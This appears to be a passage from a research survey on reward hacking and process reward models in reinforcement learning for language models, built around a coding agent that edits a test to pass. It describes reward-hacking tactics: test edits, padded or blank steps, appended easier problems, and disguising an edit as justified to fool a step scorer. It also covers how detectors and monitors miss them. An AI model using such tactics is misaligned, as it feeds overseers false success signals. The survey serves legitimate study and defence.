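The theorem is about learning a good policy from truthful outcomes, so it doesn't help find the step with the exploit when the outcome itself is corrupted. In the coding run, the grader gives a score of 1 to work that deserves 0. A learner that treats the grader's scores as the true reward gets a policy that is good at scoring highly, by editing tests if that works. Even with truthful totals, the bound applies to a policy's expected total reward, not the reward at each step, so $\hat r$ could credit the wrong step and still satisfy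 it.

### The same score on all six steps

GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. Suppose four rollouts attempt the bug fix. The six-step run and an honest repair each earn 1, and two failed attempts each earn 0. The rewards $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so every step of the six-step run, including the test edit, gets $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$. Every step of the honest repair also gets +1, and every step of the failed attempts gets −1.

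Preferences have the same problem. The Bradley-Terry model, which Jia and colleagues use for their result on preferences, gives the probability that a judge prefers rollout $\tau$ to rollout $\tau'$ as

$$\Pr(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the rollout's step rewards. Suppose one reward model gives the six steps the scores $(0,0,0,0,2,0)$, with all the credit on the test edit, and another gives $(2,0,0,0,0,0)$, with all the credit on reading the issue. Both totals are 2. Against a rollout worth 0, both models predict a preference for the six-step run with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. A judge could repeat that comparison a thousand times without giving any reason to choose one model over the other.

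Rollouts that share some of their steps can narrow this down. Suppose that the grader's reward really is a sum of step rewards, and that two more runs begin exactly as the six-step run does. In one, the agent gives up after step 4, submits, and gets 0. In the other, it edits the test at step 5 and submits without running the tests again, which earns 1. The three runs give

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4+r_5+r_6 &= 1,\\
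r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4 &= 0,\\
r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4+r_5 &= 1.
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives $r_6 = 0$, and subtracting the second from the third gives $r_5 = 1$, so the reward came from the test edit. GRPO makes a rougher version of this comparison. If all four rollouts in the earlier group start by reading the issue, that action gets +1 twice and −1 twice, and the effects roughly cancel. The test edit occurs only in a winning rollout, so it keeps its +1.

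Even in this simple case, some step rewards remain ambiguous. The first four add up to 0, but they could be $(0,0,0,0)$ or $(1,-1,0,0)$. If every agent that edits the test first opens the file in a separate step, no set of outcomes can determine how to divide the credit between opening and editing. Real rollouts also have much less in common. The median run that Li and colleagues collected has 264 commands, and once two runs diverge, even identical commands follow different histories.

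The other problem is that the equations identify which step led to the reward, but not whether that step should have been rewarded, and more rollouts can't fix this. Applied to honest runs, the same subtraction would pick out the repair to the function. Telling tampering from a real repair requires evidence from outside the grader, such as a hidden test or a reviewer who can recognize tampering.

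### Step scores from whole-rollout labels

Many researchers have tried to get step scores without paying for step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists a range of such methods under the name "implicit PRMs". Yuan and colleagues developed one of the simplest. They train a language model $\pi_\theta$ to score whole responses, and define its score by comparison with a second model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

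$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In one version of the training, each response has a label of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, and training pushes $\sigma(r_\theta(y))$ toward that label. The trained model thus learns to give correct responses a higher probability than the reference does. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the score divides into one piece per step:

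$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If the trained model gives a step eight times the probability that the reference model does, the step scores about 0.10. If it gives the step half the probability, the score is about −0.035.

They also prove what the running total of these scores means. Up to step $t$, it equals

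$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t}\right],$$

which is a kind of average over the final scores that the reference model would reach by continuing from that step. The average gives extra weight to high scores, so $q_t$ lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum. Those are the same two quantities that soft and hard labels from sampled continuations try to estimate, but this method needs no sampling.

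The equation holds for any pair of language models, however they were trained. It guarantees only that the step scores agree with the model's own score for the whole response, and that score could be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, then used the step scores to choose among sampled solutions. Their models did better than their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 of its training data, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. This is weaker evidence against step labels than it looks, because Math-Shepherd's labels also come from final answers, through sampled continuations. The experiment doesn't show whether human step labels would have helped. It also tested only choosing a good solution, which is easier than finding the bad step in one.

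Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Linking Process to Outcome* that implicit PRMs leave it unclear how an individual step relates to the final outcome. They compared several reward models trained on the same data. One of their tests used beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it depends directly on scores for unfinished work. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a budget of 100 samples, the implicit PRM reached 52.6% on 500 MATH problems, an ordinary PRM reached 60.1%, an outcome reward model reached 60.7%, and their own method reached 64.1%.

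That method learns from final answers and from labels for the first wrong step. When Zhang and colleagues removed the step labels, its accuracy at choosing among 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. With only a tenth of the step labels, it reached 47.6%. They were testing a rival to the implicit PRM, and different training choices might have narrowed the gap. Still, their results make it hard to claim that outcome labels are always enough.

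Another approach is to look for changes in the chance of success. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final outcomes to estimate, from a partial solution, how likely the finished one is to be correct. The method marks the first error using a threshold on changes in this estimate, such as a fall by half from 0.6 to 0.3 after a step. It then trains a PRM on the resulting labels.

Jia and colleagues give a theoretical reason to reward changes in the chance of success rather than the chance itself. They show that the best policy stays the same if each step's reward is its *advantage*, meaning how much the action improves on what some fixed policy would be expected to achieve from the same state. Rewarding the expected outcome after the step can change the best policy, and they construct a problem in which the policy trained on that reward falls short by at least a third of the maximum total.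 Using a value PRM's score directly as a reward has this weakness, because the score is an expected outcome of this kind.

Suppose the chance of passing the coding run's tests is 0.2 after each of the first four steps and 1 after steps 5 and 6. The chance rises by 0.8 at step 5 and doesn't change at the steps around it. Scoring steps by this change locates the exploit step but rates it as the best step in the run. AutoPSV would find no error there, and an implicit PRM trained on this grader's labels would learn to favor the edit.

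A reviewer could still use such a jump to decide where to look. But a genuine repair would also produce a jump, so the reviewer would have to inspect the action to tell whether it was a repair or an exploit.

### Measuring how early the reward is available

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) look for exploits with TRACE, a method that compares the effort a model appears to make with the effort it needs. They assume that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task. For example, a model that copies a leaked answer can write a page of plausible reasoning, but it could have given the same answer after the first line.

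TRACE cuts the model's reasoning off at several points and forces it to answer at each one. For math problems, it samples five answers at each cut and records the share that the grader would reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of reasoning used.

Suppose the cuts are at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning. An honest solution might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 at these cuts, which gives an area of about 0.28. A solution that relies on a leaked answer might earn 0.8 at the first cut and 1 at the rest, which gives an area of about 0.98. TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before RL.

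To test this, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. Some math prompts contained the answer, disguised as a problem number. In another version, the grader accepted any negative number. For code, they either put a solution in the prompt or had the grader accept any program that contained the word "else". They identified the exploits by changing the conditions. For example, if a model failed when the leaked answer was wrong, it must have been relying on the leak.

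The researchers compared TRACE with monitors, which were larger language models that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. In one test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with leaked answers, then mixed its responses to problems with and without leaks. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were exploits and the share of exploits that were flagged. On math, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while the monitor leveled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6. The monitor scored less than 0.1 because the reasoning made the copied solution look like the model's own work.

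The negative-number loophole shows why reading the reasoning can fail. Some models worked through the problem normally and added a minus sign to the final answer, so their reasoning contained almost nothing suspicious. When TRACE cut the reasoning short, the models were already giving negative answers.

TRACE scores also helped to find the loophole itself. Wang and colleagues divided responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how they differed. The model correctly identified the leaked problem numbers, but not when the responses were grouped by the monitor's verdicts. Knowing the loophole could be enough to repair a grader or a dataset without locating any step.

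The method gives one score to a whole response. The curve shows when the reward became available, but if the answer was leaked, the reward is usually available before the model has taken any step.

Tool-using agents would be a harder case. If an evaluator cut the coding run off after step 4 and graded the repository, the reward would be 0, and after step 5 it would be 1. The curve would jump at the exploit, but so late that the area under it would resemble that of an honest run. In BenchShield's annotated runs, the median first successful exploit comes 76% of the way through. TRACE might miss many exploits of this kind, since it relies on a cheating model being able to get the reward early. Wang and colleagues tested it only on reasoning that leads to a single answer or program.

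They list other limits. A model that keeps reasoning after it has solved an easy problem will get a high score without cheating, and a model that can guess the answer, as on a multiple-choice test, may too. If the model was already cheating before RL, the threshold will be too high. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the "else" loophole stopped writing any reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to cut. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach a model to hide the exploit until the end of its reasoning, though they have not tested this.

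### Deleting one action at a time

A more direct way to trace a verdict on a rollout to a step is to remove each action in turn and see how the verdict changes. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tried this in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* with a small detector they trained on a laptop. Their data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agent runs on command-line tasks. Each run has three yes-or-no labels, none of which refers to a particular step: whether the grader rewarded the run, whether the agent hacked, and whether the prompt told the agent to hack.

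The detector, a network of about 14 million parameters, turns each run into a list of 128 numbers, $f(\tau)$. Training places runs with similar labels close together and runs with different labels far apart. A simple classifier then finds the direction $w$ that best separates hacked runs from the rest.

The detector had an AUC of 0.9467 on 690 test runs from tasks it had not seen in training. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen run without a hack, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the runs without hacks, the detector caught 83% of the hacked ones. Its AUC was close to that of a frontier language model acting as judge, and Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that the detector costs about one ten-thousandth as much per run.

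To attribute the score to individual actions, they compute

$$\Delta_i = f(\tau)\cdot w - f(\tau_{-i})\cdot w,$$

where $\tau_{-i}$ is the run with action $i$ deleted. A large positive $\Delta_i$ means that the detector finds the run less suspicious without that action. On a sample of 200 test runs, about 54% of the total size of these changes in hacked runs came from the first fifth of the run. If every part of a run had counted equally, that share would have been 20%.

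Exploits probably don't happen that early. In BenchShield, the median first attempt comes 60% of the way through the run. The two collections contain different runs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Belenky and colleagues describe a pattern that would explain the gap. Agents typically inspected the grader or the test files before carrying out the exploit, and the detector seems to respond strongly to this inspection. In the coding run, it might give more weight to an early look at the test file than to the edit at step 5. That could help locate the onset, but honest agents also read test files.

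The deletions also don't show whether an action caused the reward, because Belenky and colleagues remove the action from the transcript without rerunning the task. If they deleted the test edit from the coding run, the transcript would still show the tests passing at step 6, and $\Delta_5$ would measure only how much the detector had relied on the text of the edit. To find out whether the edit earned the reward, someone would have to restore the environment, leave out the edit and grade the result.

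Removing one action at a time can also hide an exploit that the agent carried out in two ways. If an agent changes the expected value and also disables the failing test, removing either action may leave the detector's score high because the other remains. Belenky and colleagues note that their measurement can't detect such interactions.

The detector also depends heavily on what the agent writes about its actions. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning and kept only its tool calls and the terminal output, the AUC fell to 0.6213. A new detector trained on transcripts without reasoning reached 0.7631, so the actions contain some evidence, but that detector caught only 23% of the hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

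Some of the useful text may come from how the dataset was made. The agents in the hacked runs had been told to hack, and Terminal-Wrench used a language model to rewrite their messages to remove explicit references to hacking. The dataset's description mentions this rewriting only for the hacked runs, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize the style of the rewritten messages. Rewriting can also mislead the detector. When a language model rewrote the reasoning in 30 hacked runs that the detector had caught, but left the commands unchanged, 7 of them escaped detection.

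Belenky and colleagues checked the attributions by deleting each run's highest-ranked action and giving the rest to the language-model judge. The judge's AUC fell from 0.9510 to 0.9385, compared with 0.9434 when they deleted a random action. After five deletions, the ranked and random versions had the same AUC. They conclude that the detector and the judge rely on the same signal, but differences this small are weak evidence of that. They had no human labels of the exploit steps, so the study doesn't show how often the highest-ranked action was the exploit.

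## The case that process reward models are themselves gamed

A process reward model (PRM) is also a grader. Training pushes a policy to raise the PRM's scores just as it would push the policy to pass a test suite, and a learned model can give a bad step a high score. Critics conclude that step-level feedback gives the policy one more thing to exploit. DeepSeek made this argument in early 2025, based on a single abandoned attempt. Other researchers have since tested the argument by training policies against PRMs and comparing the PRMs' scores with the real results.

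General guides to the field contradict each other on whether process reward models (PRMs) are easier to hack than outcome reward models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists outcome reward models as easier to hack and PRMs as harder. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* rates outcome models as the most resistant to hacking and warns that a policy can raise a PRM's score with wordy, empty steps. Part of the disagreement is about what "outcome" means, since the survey's rating refers to scores based on a known answer rather than learned outcome models.

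Researchers already knew that learned reward models that score whole responses can be gamed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the score the policy was trained to maximize kept improving. Researchers did not yet know whether judging every step would prevent this.

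### Edits that should and should not change the score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs by editing solutions, searching for token sequences that raise the score, and training policies on the score alone.

The researchers built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o make controlled edits to solutions from ProcessBench. Four kinds of edit leave the mathematics intact, so the score should barely change. The other four break the link between the question and the reasoning or add a false assumption, so the score should fall sharply. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers inspected those that had changed the score by more than 0.5.

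They tested two PRMs with 7 billion parameters each. Skywork's is a value PRM, and they used its score for the last step as the score for the solution. Qwen's learned to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score. The average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
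| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The averages reported by Tiwari and colleagues show that each PRM misses some serious faults, but they don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution exactly as fluent as before, yet Qwen's score fell by 0.85. It is less clear which faults each PRM misses, because the paper is inconsistent. According to its text, Skywork reliably penalizes a solution to the wrong question and Qwen mostly fails to, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

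Swapping in an unrelated question is the edit that most resembles an exploit, since a policy could correctly solve an easier problem than the one it was given. An average score drop of 0.2 or 0.3 suggests that many such solutions would still score well.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, used only edits that preserve the final answer. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 math problems and put an error into half of them. Discarding unusable solutions left 4,687. They made three kinds of edit: inserting steps that restate earlier work, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding confident phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

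The tests covered five process reward models (PRMs) and scored each solution by averaging its step scores. Inserting restatements raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions with Qwen's PRM and 38.8% with DeepSeek's. Reordering steps raised it by that much for 32.8% of solutions with Math-Shepherd and 30.2% with Skywork. Adding confident phrases did so for at most 13.9% of solutions.

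The edits also weakened the connection between score and correctness. Reordering cut Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness from 0.381 to about 0.229. To explain such drops, Shihab and colleagues treat the edit as adding noise $\eta$ to the original score $S$. If the noise has nothing to do with correctness or with the original score, the new correlation is

$$\rho' = \rho \, \frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}},$$

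where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_\eta$ are the standard deviations of the score and the noise. Under that assumption, Math-Shepherd's drop corresponds to noise about 1.3 times as large as the original spread in scores.

Some of the effect of reordering on PRM scores may be legitimate, because a solution that uses a quantity before defining it should score differently. Human annotators examined 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer had valid reasoning. The researchers removed the invalid ones they found, but nobody checked most of the others by hand.

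PRM-BiasBench and EST-PRM seem to disagree about padding, but they test different edits and score them differently. PRM-BiasBench lengthened the wording of existing steps, which hardly affected the score from Qwen's PRM. EST-PRM added restatements as new steps, which often raised the score. The scoring method matters because an extra step that scores well can raise an average but can't raise the lowest score. If four steps average 0.6 and the policy adds two restatements that score 0.9, the average becomes 0.7. Some of a PRM's weakness therefore comes from how developers combine its scores.

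Shihab and colleagues also tried three simple defenses on Math-Shepherd. The best one takes the lower of two scores, one from the PRM and one from a small language model acting as critic. It caught 34% of the reordered solutions and 19% of the padded ones, with false-alarm rates of 5% to 6%. Even that result may be hard to reproduce in practice, because the method flags an edited solution by comparing its score with the original's, and a developer looking at a policy's rollout has no unedited original.

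Researchers, not a policy seeking reward, made the edits in both studies. The edits show weaknesses that a policy could exploit, but not whether it would find them during ordinary training.

### Token sequences that raise the score

Tiwari and colleagues next searched for token sequences that would raise a PRM's score when added to flawed solutions. They ran the search on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME and tested the resulting sequences on eight solutions to problems from 2025.

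A 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM was highly vulnerable. Adding 100 tokens to the 2025 solutions raised the average score it gave them from 0.305 to 0.924, though the reasoning was as flawed as before. The added tokens were typically formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average score rose much less, from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

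Tiwari and colleagues think Qwen's PRM held up because they used its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Extra tokens can't help much if the solution still contains a wrong step with a low score. Each set had only eight solutions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the small Skywork PRM and the other two is large.

### Training on the PRM's score alone

In the third test, the researchers trained a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME problems. They used GRPO with the PRM's score as the only reward, and checked the policy's final answers separately.

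With the small Skywork PRM as grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME stayed near zero and peaked at 3–4%, equivalent to about one of its 30 problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong.

With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had collapsed to writing only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

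That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a PRM trained to detect the first error has no basis for lowering its score. The score is arguably correct under the PRM's training labels, and the mistake was to treat the absence of errors as evidence of a solution.

Qwen's PRM had resisted the token search, so doing well on that test did not predict how it would hold up in training. A plausible reason is that the flawed steps stayed in the solution during the token search and kept the lowest score down, while in training the policy could leave them out.

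### How much of the gain was style

The Skywork run left it unclear whether the policy was reasoning better without yet getting the right answers or had found a style that the PRM scored highly. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same, then scored them again.

The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average. The trained policy's scored 0.641, and after rewording they scored 0.472. The calculation is

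$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total gain} &= 0.641 - 0.246 = 0.395,\\
\text{lost after rewording} &= 0.641 - 0.472 = 0.169,\\
\text{share due to style} &= 0.169 / 0.395 \approx 43\%.
\end{aligned}
$$

Rewording ordinary solutions in PRM-BiasBench lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average, so the 0.169 drop probably isn't a general penalty for reworded text. A stronger check would have been to reword the untrained policy's solutions too and score them with the same small PRM.

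Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% of the gain, which remained after rewording, the content component. It doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning improved, since accuracy was close to zero throughout training. A policy could also raise its score by choosing longer derivations or more impressive methods, which rewording would not remove. The 43% is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of the gain unrelated to solving the problems.

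The training test was limited to one small policy, two PRMs and few problems. The problems were so far beyond the policy that it could hardly have raised its score by solving more of them. The test also left out an outcome reward, which many developers would include. A critic could fairly say that the study shows what happens when a weak policy has no legitimate way to earn reward.

### Larger policies and a partial outcome reward

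Experiments in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* address several of those limits. The researchers trained three Qwen policies, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. They chose no new labels for their own PRM, which they trained on the solutions in PRM800K without the human step labels, and compared it with a PRM trained on the same solutions with the labels. The policies could already solve many problems of this difficulty. Each policy was trained with each PRM three times using PURE, which bases the reward roughly on the lowest step score.

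Every policy eventually hacked the process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels. One of the 7-billion-parameter policies collapsed in fewer than 50 training iterations, while the smallest policy lasted several hundred. After the collapse, the policies wrote blank or nearly blank responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

Adding a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems did not prevent the collapse. In one comparison with the smallest policy, the collapse even came earlier. A larger share of checked answers might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

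The smallest policy was learning something useful before it collapsed. Its last saved version before the hacking began solved 74.7% of 500 held-out MATH problems, compared with 70.0% for the same policy trained on correct answers alone. Stopping training at that point would have given a good result, but choosing when to stop requires a measure of success other than the PRM's score.

The PRM trained without labels did much better. Two of the three policies completed training on its score alone with no sign of hacking. One, a 7-billion-parameter policy specialized in mathematics, reached 82.9% on the same 500 problems, compared with 80.1% when it trained on correct answers. These runs are the best evidence against the claim that training on a PRM's score always ends in hacking.

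The third policy, a general-purpose one, eventually hacked this PRM too. Around iteration 100, it began writing one correct opening step and then stopping. For example, when asked to solve an absolute value equation, it only split the equation into two cases. The PRM scored such responses at 0.94 to 0.99. Like the sentence that Tiwari's policy learned, these responses contained nothing false for the PRM to detect.

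To see where the difference between the PRMs came from, the researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train another one on labels from the PRM trained without human labels. With this new PRM, the policy put a whole solution into one long step instead of giving blank responses. The kind of exploit therefore seems to depend mainly on the labels rather than the training method.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found a milder version of the same failure. When they used a PRM's combined score as the reward, the score rose during training while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports PRM-based runs that reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 steps when the response format was unconstrained.

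Agrawal and colleagues also compared PRM scores with correctness on three sets of problems. The two agreed reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. This weakens the main argument for using step scores in training, which is that they can guide a policy on problems it rarely solves.

### An agent that improved and then got worse

Those policies all wrote mathematics. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Sanjiban Choudhury of Cornell University trained an agent on ALFWorld, a text game where the player does household tasks by typing commands such as "go to shelf 1". The policy and the PRM were both based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

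Choudhury trained a value PRM on many of the agent's games, then trained the agent to choose actions that the PRM rated highly. The game determined whether a task was complete, so Choudhury could compare the PRM's score with a trustworthy measure of success.

In the run mentioned earlier, with the PRM trained on 10,000 games, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps and dropped from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's score on validation tasks kept rising. Anyone watching only that score would have thought the agent was still improving.

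Choudhury gives two reasons why a policy might over-optimize a process reward model (PRM). The policy may move away from the kind of play that the PRM learned from, or the PRM may have seen too few games to generalize. He tried to detect the problem by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy started exploiting one of them, but all of their scores rose. He considers it an open question how to detect over-optimization without measuring actual success.

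Retraining the PRM helped. Choudhury repeatedly collected new games from the latest agent, trained a new PRM on them, and used it to train the agent again. On unfamiliar tasks, success rose from 64.9% to 73.9% after one round, 85.8% after two and 88.1% after three. Each new PRM's training data included whatever the latest agent had done to earn an undeserved score in the previous round.

Training on PRM scores did make the agent much better, so PRMs can be useful as rewards. But these results show that a score can be informative early in a round and misleading later. The correction also relied on the game reporting success accurately, which the test suite in the six-step coding run does not do.

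### A step-level reward with nothing to exploit

The experiments so far don't show whether the trouble comes from rewarding the process at all or from the errors in a particular grader. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, separated these explanations by building a task in which a program can score the process exactly.

In the task, a set of rules determines whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the agent's role and the tool it wants to use. A language model has to state the decision and name the features responsible for it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations, a program can check them all to determine which features mattered. The true score falls if the model leaves out a feature that mattered or names one that didn't. This score rates the reasons for a decision rather than each step in a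 rollout, but it is still a reward for the process.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on this exact score. On rules it had not seen in training, its average true score rose from 0.731 to 0.871 over two runs. They then replaced the exact score with a flawed one that checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision. The flawed score does not penalize naming extra features, and the model learned to name more of them. In one case it listed eight features when three had determined the decision. The flawed score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

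Rewarding the process worked when the grader was exact, but backfired when the grader gave too much credit for something the model could easily do more of. Rewarding only the decision didn't help either, because the model soon got every decision right. All its attempts then earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Training with a language model as judge produced a policy about as good as training on the exact score did, apparently because the judge's mistakes rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher. This is evidence against the view that any learned grader of the process will fail. However, most of the graders in the study were deliberately damaged programs, and none was a PRM of the usual kind. Training on the flawed check lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, compared with training on the exact score, though by varying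 amounts. For most coding tasks, nobody has an exact score for each step to compare a PRM with.

### What a high step score means after training

These results matter most for locating an exploit when the policy was trained against the same PRM that the reviewer wants to use. Suppose developers train the coding agent on both the test suite and a PRM. Editing the test at step 5 earns the outcome reward, but the PRM might give the edit a low score. The policy could earn both rewards by keeping the edit and making it look justified, for instance by first writing that the expected value is out of date. A high PRM score for step 5 may then show only that training raised the score.

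A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much information the score could lose. Say that a reviewer thinks a step has a 10% chance of being an exploit. Before training against the PRM, 90% of honest steps and 20% of exploit steps get a high score. Seeing a high score then lowers the chance of an exploit to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 2.4\%.$$

If training teaches the policy to get a high score for 90% of its exploit steps as well, the same calculation gives 10%, the reviewer's starting estimate. The score no longer carries any information about honesty, even though the PRM hasn't changed.

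None of these studies planted an exploit in a coding run and tested whether a PRM could find it after training, so we don't know how much information is lost in practice. The policies were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters in the studies that report a size. A more capable policy could earn more of its reward legitimately, which might reduce the pressure to game the PRM, but it might also find exploits that are harder to recognize than a blank response.

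A reviewer could easily check a suspicious step by rewording it and scoring it again. If the score drops a lot, it probably depended on style. A stable score is less informative, because more than half of the gain in the Skywork run survived rewording without making the answers correct.

A reviewer could also consult a PRM that wasn't used in training. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses, though they haven't tested this. Choudhury's attempt to use several PRMs failed, which suggests that training them on different parts of the same data isn't enough. A PRM trained on different labels, or on recent rollouts with independently checked results, would be less likely to share the blind spot that the policy had learned to exploit.

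## How combining step scores creates loopholes, and the proposed repairs

A policy can game a process reward model (PRM) even when the PRM scores every step correctly. Training needs a rule for combining the scores, either into one number for the whole rollout or into a credit for each step that includes the scores of later steps. The policy can often raise the result by writing more or fewer steps without improving any of them.

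### The same scores under different rules

A three-step solution to a math problem might have step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with an error in the last step. The policy could insert three trivial steps before the error, such as restatements of the question, that score 0.9 each. It could also replace the whole solution with one empty remark, which would score 0.9 because nothing in it is wrong.

| Rule | Original | Padded | One empty step |
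|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| Last score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The sum rewards padding, and the mean rewards both tricks. The minimum and the product don't reward padding, but they favor the empty remark over an honest attempt that contains a mistake. The product also penalizes length, since ten sound steps at 0.9 each multiply to only 0.35. *SPARE* (2025) describes the minimum and the product as common choices, but uses the last step's score because it gave better results. With some PRMs, a policy could raise that score by adding a harmless sentence after the error.

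The choice of rule also affects whether a reviewer can see an exploit. Suppose a run has 264 commands, the median in Li and colleagues' collection, and the PRM gives 0.1 to the one offending command and 0.9 to the rest. The mean is 0.897, almost the same as the 0.9 it would be without the exploit. The minimum is 0.1, and the reviewer can trace it to the offending command.

### Three exploits in one set of training runs

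*ScalePRM* reports that a policy found several of these loopholes during training. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained with GRPO, with 16 solutions sampled per problem. The PRM was a 14-billion-parameter language model that explains its judgment of each step, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The paper tested four formulas for turning the PRM's output into a reward, and the policy's exploit depended on the formula.

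The simplest reward is the final verdict, $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. With this reward, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then add a different problem that it could solve. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a question about walking speed whose correct answer was 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The PRM gave the response a reward of 1. Accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

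This exploit does involve a mistake by the PRM, which let the appended problem decide the verdict. The researchers fixed it outside the PRM by changing the reward to

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \cdot y,$$

where the first factor is 1 only if the response has a single answer section, a single boxed result and nothing after the answer. With that check in place, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on known correct answers. A program can easily check that a math solution contains one answer. It would be harder to write such a rule for a coding agent, which may have good reasons to touch many files.

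The researchers then added the share of steps that the PRM marks as correct, $k/n$:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \cdot \left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right).$$

The policy responded by splitting its work into smaller steps. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, and some of them only stated that a number written in base $b$ is a number in base $b$. If the PRM marks two steps wrong in each version, padding raises $k/n$ from 0.895 to 0.949. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so even this small gain can be enough to favor the longer one. This formula gave the worst accuracy of the four.

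Another version, Selective Advantage, had a similar problem. It starts with the advantage from the final verdict and sets it to zero wherever it conflicts with the PRM's judgment of a step, so correct steps in a failed solution get no penalty and wrong steps in a successful one get no credit. The policy again wrote more and more steps, and the PRM found few errors in the long solutions. *ScalePRM* concludes that most steps then keep their advantages, which makes the selection pointless. This is true of successful solutions, but in failed ones the formula removes the penalty from every step the PRM marks correct, so a long wrong solution could receive almost no penalty.

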